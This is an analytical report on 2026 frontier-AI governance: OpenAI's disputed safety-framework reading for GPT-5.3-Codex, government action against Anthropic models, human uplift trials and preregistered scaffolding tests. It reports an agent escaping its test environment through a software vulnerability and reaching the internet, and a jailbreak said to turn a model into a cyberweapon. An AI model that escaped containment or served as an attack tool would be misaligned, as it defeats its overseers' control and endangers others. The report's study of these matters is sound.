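OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out, because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

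This was a cautious decision. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The two models scored 87% and 90% on the test meant to measure consistency, a difference of about three runs out of 102. If that test decided the matter, OpenAI could easily have dismissed the difference as noise.

The framework lists several responses for a model at this level. One is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when there is "large-scale internal deployment", with details in Appendix C.2.

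The line covers internal deployment, which means use of the model by OpenAI's own staff and systems. The framework has separate requirements for preventing misuse by the public, and OpenAI reported many safeguards against it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI largely conceded this in the system card. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitors reviewed the model's work after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way a report on internal safeguards would require. The dispute was therefore about whether the requirement applied.

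OpenAI said it did not. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model hadn't demonstrated such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of the company's own experts.

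Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release.

### Testing both readings against the text

OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the risk column of the same table row, which also has a column for safeguards. The first danger in the risk column is that attackers could use the model to carry out many more cyberattacks. The second is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control over every other risk.

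The safeguard column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which helps OpenAI's case. If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, the misalignment safeguards must address the second risk, which arises only when a model is also autonomous. The word "guidelines" also suggests something looser than a rule.

But the line's only condition is that the internal deployment be large-scale. The drafters could have added another, as they did when they limited the neighbouring line on misuse to external deployment. A rule is also often broader than the reason for it. A town may set a low speed limit near a school because children cross the road there, but the limit still applies when no child is in sight.

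Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that a developer can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy tests showing that the model cannot act alone in the way the threat model describes. So under the framework, if a High model lacks autonomy, the company argues this in a safeguards report, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the evidence is good enough. On OpenAI's reading, a model without autonomy would never need the report that is supposed to show it lacks autonomy.

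The two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is:

| Long-range autonomy of a High model | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Ruled out by good tests | Required, but the tests can satisfy the requirement | Not required |
| Uncertain | Required, and a lack of autonomy can't be assumed | Not required, as OpenAI applied it |

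GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also applied opposite burdens of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking such autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

The two abilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as being able to execute "a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model" without human direction, and gives a cyberattack as an example. A model can rate High in cybersecurity in two ways, one of which is by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that can comes close to meeting the definition of autonomy.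 The two still differ because autonomy can include deceiving people when an attack depends on it, and because the testers gave the model its objective. But OpenAI had little basis to be confident about autonomy while it was unsure about automated attacks.

The test results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular. It would be hard to claim that the tests had shown the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, though a reasonable person could think so.

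The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, since its reading matches the risk column and it had no obvious reason to want safeguards against a risk that couldn't arise. But a published criterion binds a company only if outsiders can rely on its wording. If the company can add an unwritten condition after a model reaches the threshold, outsiders can't know in advance what it has promised.

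### A clarification on the day of release

OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document where it announced that the model was High. The change therefore came after the result, it made the requirement easier to meet, and OpenAI alone judged it correct. The company did disclose the change prominently enough for critics to find it within days. Without that disclosure, outsiders might have taken much longer to notice that the safeguards were missing.

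OpenAI could have avoided most of the problem by amending the framework in January. SB 53 would have allowed this, as long as OpenAI published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, but it has to be honest about it.

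By calling the change a clarification, OpenAI also avoided the question of whether it was a "material modification". If the condition had always been part of the framework, OpenAI had modified nothing and did not have to give the public a justification. A new condition would seem material, because it determined whether a whole class of safeguards applied. The law gives no test for distinguishing a clarification from a modification. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but the April 2025 text still seemed to be in force ten months later.

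### What authorities have done

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No authority seems to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. An investigation could be under way in private, so the lack of public action doesn't show that the state accepted OpenAI's reading.

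Officials did act on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a later failure of the kind the disputed line was meant to prevent. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several states complained that an agent had escaped its test environment by exploiting a software vulnerability and had then reached the internet. The states relied on other laws. They believed that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the same incident on 16 November, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

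The July break-in makes OpenAI's narrow reading look less prudent. The company had decided in February that it didn't yet need to meet its own standard for containing models used internally, and five months later it failed to contain some such models. The agents involved ran on newer models, so the break-in doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that the missing safeguards would have stopped its successors.

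After the break-in, Calvin and Johnston cited the framework again, telling Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, where the duty to halt development begins. As in February, anyone could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published text, but the company decided what the text meant. Under SB 53, a court could settle such a dispute if the state chose to bring a case.

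### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The law otherwise follows SB 53 closely. Developers write their own criteria, and the law appears to treat later changes in much the same way, so a company could still rewrite a criterion first and justify it afterwards. The shorter reporting deadline would at least make it harder for a company to revise its framework before outsiders learn what went wrong. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A developer that expects to earn more than the penalty by releasing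 a model a few days earlier has little financial reason to wait.

An Illinois law, SB 315, addresses the question of who judges compliance by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An independent auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would have had to choose between the two readings of the disputed line and give an opinion. Audits would also give companies a reason to remove ambiguities beforehand, although they could do so by weakening the text. The main drawback is delay, because an annual audit may come many months after a release, when the company has already replaced the model. Auditors can also apply only criteria that are clear enough to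 check.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring criteria ahead of time. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on the Code could look like. For each main risk, the developer defines tiers of ability, including at least one that its models haven't yet reached, describes the safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when its models will reach it. Anthropic's promise to define level 4 before reaching level 3 had the same purpose, while OpenAI's Critical level, which had no safeguard standard when Astra arrived, seems to fall short. A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours, which is much easier to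 check than most real tiers. However, the Code doesn't prescribe these definitions, so a company can choose vaguer ones. Signatories also agree to record later changes in a changelog, with reasons, and to send each updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. That is much faster than California's 30 days, but outsiders still have no chance to object before a change takes effect.

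### A decision without published criteria: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI's critics could quote a public criterion in February, but the US government had published no criterion for such a decision when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to design, by 1 August, a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models.

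Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government hadn't published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thought it was probably relying on export control rules, which let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. No government had previously used these rules this way to control access to an AI model.

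The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It also said the government had known about these before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

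A published criterion could have settled much of this. For example, the rule could have required taking a model down if a jailbreak gives attackers substantially more help than other public models do. Testers could then have run the same jailbreak requests through Fable and GPT-5.5 and compared the results. If the rule had instead counted any working attack on an important system, Anthropic's comparison would have been irrelevant. Without a rule, each side could argue from the standard that suited it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold.

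It was also hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the jailbreak, but they had no earlier standard to cite when people accused them of singling out a company they disliked.

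The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, in a letter described in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Customers around the world had been without access for almost three weeks. Meanwhile, other developers had to guess what might lead to a similar order.

The uncertainty outlasted the withdrawal. In an October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) argues that because the administration hadn't released its framework, outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to countries that run their own safety tests.

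Conner had described some of the practical effects two months earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. Conner thinks OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name after what had happened to Anthropic. He also warns that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give political allies early access or hold back a favoured company's competitors. He offers this as a hypothetical and grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

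The government could publish the level of ability that triggers a restriction, the procedure for deciding, and the means of appeal, while keeping its cyber tests secret. If it published the tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and some of the tasks might help attackers. Schools similarly publish the pass mark but keep the exam questions secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls on the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and on Congress to write them into law.

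Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar request shortly before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found it unacceptably risky, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

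## Trials with human participants: biology novices and software developers

Many safety criteria depend on how much a model helps its users, whether they are planning an attack or doing AI research. Two trials from 2025 measured this help by comparing work done with and without AI. Biology novices did no better with AI on the main measure, and experienced software developers took longer with it.

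### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people who spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a Massachusetts laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Both groups used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

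Active Site registered the trial before participants started. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.76 in a one-sided test for a benefit from AI).

The team changed some of its criteria after the trial began. On the second day, so many people were failing the introductory pipetting exercise that the team lowered the standard for moving on. After the last session, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because it had given participants too little material to produce the original amount. The team also replaced the planned statistical test, which works badly when successes are rare, with one from a detailed analysis plan that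 it registered after the trial had begun.

The team could see that few people were succeeding, so these changes were not wholly independent of the results. But nobody who assessed samples or analysed data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician had assigned the groups. Two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from different groups before testing. The researchers therefore couldn't tell which group a change would favour. Evans recommended this kind of blinding for changes to medical trials.

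### Two headlines from the same data

The team chose the size of the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the internet group had only five successes, the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

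The preset comparison gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of success rates, so AI may have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. This is too uncertain to conclude that AI didn't help, but it is evidence against the very large effects that some people feared.

The later analysis supports a more worrying headline. Because so few people finished, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

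Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses because the steps are not independent. Participants must pass each step in a task to reach the next, so a few persistent people can raise their group's figures at every step. The pooled analysis is more careful, and the team got similar results with other statistical models. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval still includes the possibility of no benefit.

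If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have used the cell-growing task to announce that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills. In that task, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The team had planned to compare four tasks separately and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if AI had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

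Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the null result first, followed by a "positive trend" that the organisation says is not statistically significant. But right after the two completion rates, it gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the effect of AI, which matches the later model, not the preset comparison. The upper end, which matters most for safety, is nearly the same in both analyses, but the later model's lower end makes it look less likely that AI hindered the novices.

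The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, was one of the trial's three funders and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and outsiders can check the main outcome against the registration.

### What experts expected, and what came next

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. People with strong general forecasting records were the most accurate, though they also expected AI to help.

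The institute also asked the forecasters how different trial results would change their risk estimates. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They said this would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The actual result changed their estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

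Results were very different in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% when they could use AI. One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups of the wet-lab trial did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

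Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looked at a step in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were among those they had requested. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

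Twelve people in the AI group completed the DNA task. If 56 people started with a workable plan, about 21% of them succeeded at the manual part. If only 29 did, the figure is 41%, and manual skill looks like much less of a barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues changed how they coded this step after the results were public, and they acknowledge that people with the wrong pieces might have failed anyway. But their reason for the change is sound, and the change doesn't alter the number who succeeded, so the preset result stands. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with those models.

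### METR's trial of software developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

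METR measured how long developers took to finish jobs they had defined before knowing whether AI was allowed. Defining the job first matters because AI can change what people count as a task. Some earlier studies measured lines of code, which can rise if AI writes longer code, or the number of changes submitted, which can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but their measured time had increased by 19%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

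The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers reported their own times, although most recorded their screens. Fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. They knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same developers. METR (2025) discussed these limits again in a post about science communication because it worried that people would overgeneralise from the trial.

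The finding about self-reports is probably more useful for safety thresholds than the finding of a slowdown, because it casts doubt on staff surveys like Anthropic's. The size of the error may differ considerably with current models, so nobody can correct today's surveys with the 2025 figure.

### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explained that METR no longer trusted the method. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

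Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI saves no time on seven of them and 48 minutes on each of the other three, or 24% overall. If the developer submits only those seven, the trial will find no benefit.

METR's raw estimates did point towards a speed-up. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR had added to these problems by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, so it can't tell how many people declined to take part because of the lower pay.

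METR therefore cast doubt on its own criterion after seeing the results, and its doubts favored the conclusion its researchers already expected. That would normally be suspicious, but METR published the raw estimates and the data, and based its explanation on what the developers told it. It also didn't replace the disappointing figure with a better one, and called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed-up.

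A reader who wanted a larger effect could have found one in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. This outside reanalysis arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, compared with an overall estimate of about 6% from METR's data. Its author deliberately made assumptions that favoured a high figure, to see how much the missing developers and tasks might matter, and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

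METR listed six ways forward, including giving everybody the same task, which it tried in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

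Nobody in the pilot has to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and METR chooses the tasks, so participants can't hold any back. But the pilot measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, on which AI may do unusually well. The 1.8 figure therefore can't be compared with the 19% slowdown to show how much AI has improved, and it doesn't mean that AI research as a whole is moving 1.8 times as fast.

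### Trials take longer than model releases

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Participants were given new models as they came out, but they got GPT-5 only 15 days before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The trial therefore mostly measured models that their developers had replaced before the results were published.

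Six days after the paper appeared, Anthropic mentioned this delay when it explained why it was replacing its pause commitment. Anthropic didn't name the trial it had supported, but this was probably the one, since Hong and colleagues thank several of its staff for their help. The complaint is fair, but the delay comes less from fixing the design in advance than from recruiting people, training them in safety and waiting while they work. A team that hadn't chosen its main outcome before the trial would have waited just as long and learned less.

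Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and keeping quick tests for each model. The trials would show how much a given score on the quick tests matters in a laboratory.

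His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly. That works for a model the company runs on its own computers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded. Results would also still lag behind the models. If each trial took eight months from start to publication and a new one began every six months, the latest published result would always be about models between eight and fourteen months old. Faster analysis would help at least as much as more frequent trials.

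The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology test questions, and adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, since this one took a team of four more than a year. Active Site plans to repeat the design, which would let it test newer models on the same tasks and measure the same outcome. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December.

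### Whether a result would have changed a decision

None of the three companies whose models the novices used seems to have said beforehand what result would change its safeguards. Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8 times for its own Opus 4 trial, but that limit applied to scores for written plans. It had switched on its stricter safeguards a month before the novices started, so a bad result would mostly have confirmed a decision it had already made. It deserves some credit for not using the null result to justify relaxing the safeguards. In his post, Righetti asks companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to think about what results should trigger their use.

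Amazon comes closest to having done this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. Under the main criterion, access to the model had to improve at least one measure of quality by a statistically significant amount and at least a tenth of its scale. This had to hold both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an existing plan.

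Only the radiological plans met the criterion. Before broader release, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon applied a numerical rule, got an unwelcome result and acted on it, which is rare. But it designed the rule and judged the result itself, and the main text of the paper cites no dated public record of the thresholds. The second test may also make the model look safer than it is, because Amazon had trained it on the weaknesses found in the first test.

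Another weakness of a rule that calls for action only after a significant result is that small trials rarely produce one. If Active Site's trial had been a release test under such a rule, a model that doubled a novice's odds of success would have had a 64% chance of passing. A safer rule would require the top of the confidence interval to be below a limit set beforehand. The interval for the mid-2025 models reached 2.62, so they would have narrowly passed with a limit of 2.8 times but failed with a limit of two. In that case, the developer could have cleared them only by running a larger trial.

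The difference matters for the small trials that developers have time to run before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection ran the trial to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, and acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. Its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are still at an early stage.

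## Preregistered tests of AI models

The laboratory trial of biology novices cost $1.9 million and ran for eight weeks, so it was impractical to repeat it twenty times and publish the best result. Researchers who experiment only on AI models can easily do that. In 2023 the economist John Horton and his colleagues wrote of preregistration that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

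Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, draws the opposite conclusion in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. If another attempt takes almost no time or money, a researcher can keep trying until one works and report only that one.

### The case for registering cheap experiments

Vaccaro is concerned with behavioural experiments, in which researchers put a model through economic games, moral dilemmas or similar situations to see what it does. These experiments are cheap to rerun and easy to adjust. A researcher can change the prompt, the model, the randomness of the answers or the treatment of refusals, and needn't mention the versions that failed. Experiments on people leave researchers just as much freedom, but each new version takes time and money. Ordinary AI benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave less to adjust.

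To show how much a researcher's choices can affect a result, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her scale, zero means no anchoring, and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above one, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

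Some of that spread is probably real, since the nine models may behave differently. But when a paper reports results for three hand-picked models, it looks as if someone has checked that the finding generalises, and readers can't tell that no one has.

Her template asks researchers to record, before collecting data:

- the exact model version, settings and full text of every prompt
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule
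- what they will do with refusals and garbled answers
- the prompt and version of any AI model that grades the answers
- how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment.

Researchers who plan to show that a result holds across several models must name all the models beforehand and report the results for each. The template also allows a design to change along the way if researchers state the rule for changing it in advance. For example, a researcher might write that if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, the model will get 500 more tokens of context.

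The hardest objection for Vaccaro to answer is that researchers can run a study before registering it. By Horton's figures, trying 500 prompts takes about four hours and costs $500. A researcher can then register the prompt that worked, run it again and call the result preregistered. If the questions are the same and the model's answers vary little, the second run will mostly reproduce the first run's results.

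Vaccaro replies that her template makes researchers disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. She grants that a dishonest researcher can lie, but thinks lying becomes riskier once there is a record to check. The template won't stop a determined cheat, but it should help with honest researchers who would otherwise forget to mention their failed attempts, and who may well account for most of the problem. A stronger safeguard would be to register a test on something the researcher can't have tried yet, such as an unreleased model.

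Vaccaro argues that publishing code is no substitute for preregistration, because the code reproduces only the version of the test that researchers kept, not the ones they discarded. Some machine learning researchers think publishing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun it. She adds that preregistration need not discourage unplanned discoveries, because researchers can still report them if they label them exploratory.

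### Testing safety inside a scaffold

Developers often measure a model's safety by sending it questions directly, but many users use the model through a scaffold, a program that calls it several times, gives it tools or splits up its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a large preregistered test of whether the safety scores still hold when the model runs in a scaffold.

He tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. Each answered questions directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

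The 2,617 questions came from benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing the right requests. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

He registered four hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry. He expected scaffolds to change safety scores, and expected the change to vary with the model, the benchmark and the complexity of the scaffold. He also registered that he would treat any change within two percentage points either way as negligible. This margin is useful because, with 60,000 answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

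Before scoring, software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced each answer. This blinding mattered for the 19% of answers that another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged. The rest were multiple-choice, and software compared them with a key.

| Arrangement | Safe answers | Change from direct questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) |
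| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) |

The small drops with ReAct and the critic were statistically significant, but inside the margin. Only map-reduce made a difference that matters.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Suppose a developer had promised to release only models that answer safely at least 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 would have passed when asked directly (85.2%) and failed in map-reduce (about 70%). A decision rule based on such a benchmark therefore has to specify the scaffold. Gringras also advises against basing release decisions on a single combined safety score. He estimated the reliability of his own combined score at 0.25 on a scale from zero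 to one, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

Gringras also registered four narrower predictions, and only one came true. The critic made models slightly less sycophantic, as he predicted. He expected scaffolds in general to make models answer "unknown" more often when a question about bias gave too little information, but ReAct didn't. He also expected the critic to increase needless refusals, which it did not clearly do. He predicted no change on the truthfulness questions, but map-reduce cut the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

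The hypothesis about complexity passed its registered test, but the pass is misleading because the whole trend came from map-reduce. Direct questions, ReAct and the critic all scored about the same.

Part of that drop was a testing artifact. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options mostly didn't reach the calls that worked on the parts. Gringras restored the options for five of the models on 200 questions. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

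Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy and 4.8 points better on bias when they wrote their own answers. He scored the two formats with different methods, which may explain part of the gaps. He fixed this design before collecting the data but still calls it exploratory, because he got the idea from the main results.

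### Deviations and a change of scorer

Gringras publishes a table of departures from his plan. He added Mistral as a sixth model and replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one. A configuration error capped answers in the scaffolds at half the registered length. He had planned to repeat the analysis in at least 1,000 different ways but ran 18 main versions and 384 exploratory ones. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 main versions.

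Two other departures are more awkward. The "sycophancy" questions he first registered tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. He added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the originals as a control. He also promised new questions in a second registration, for a follow-up experiment, but all 600 were already in the main study. He didn't run the registered tests on them, and presents those results only as descriptive.

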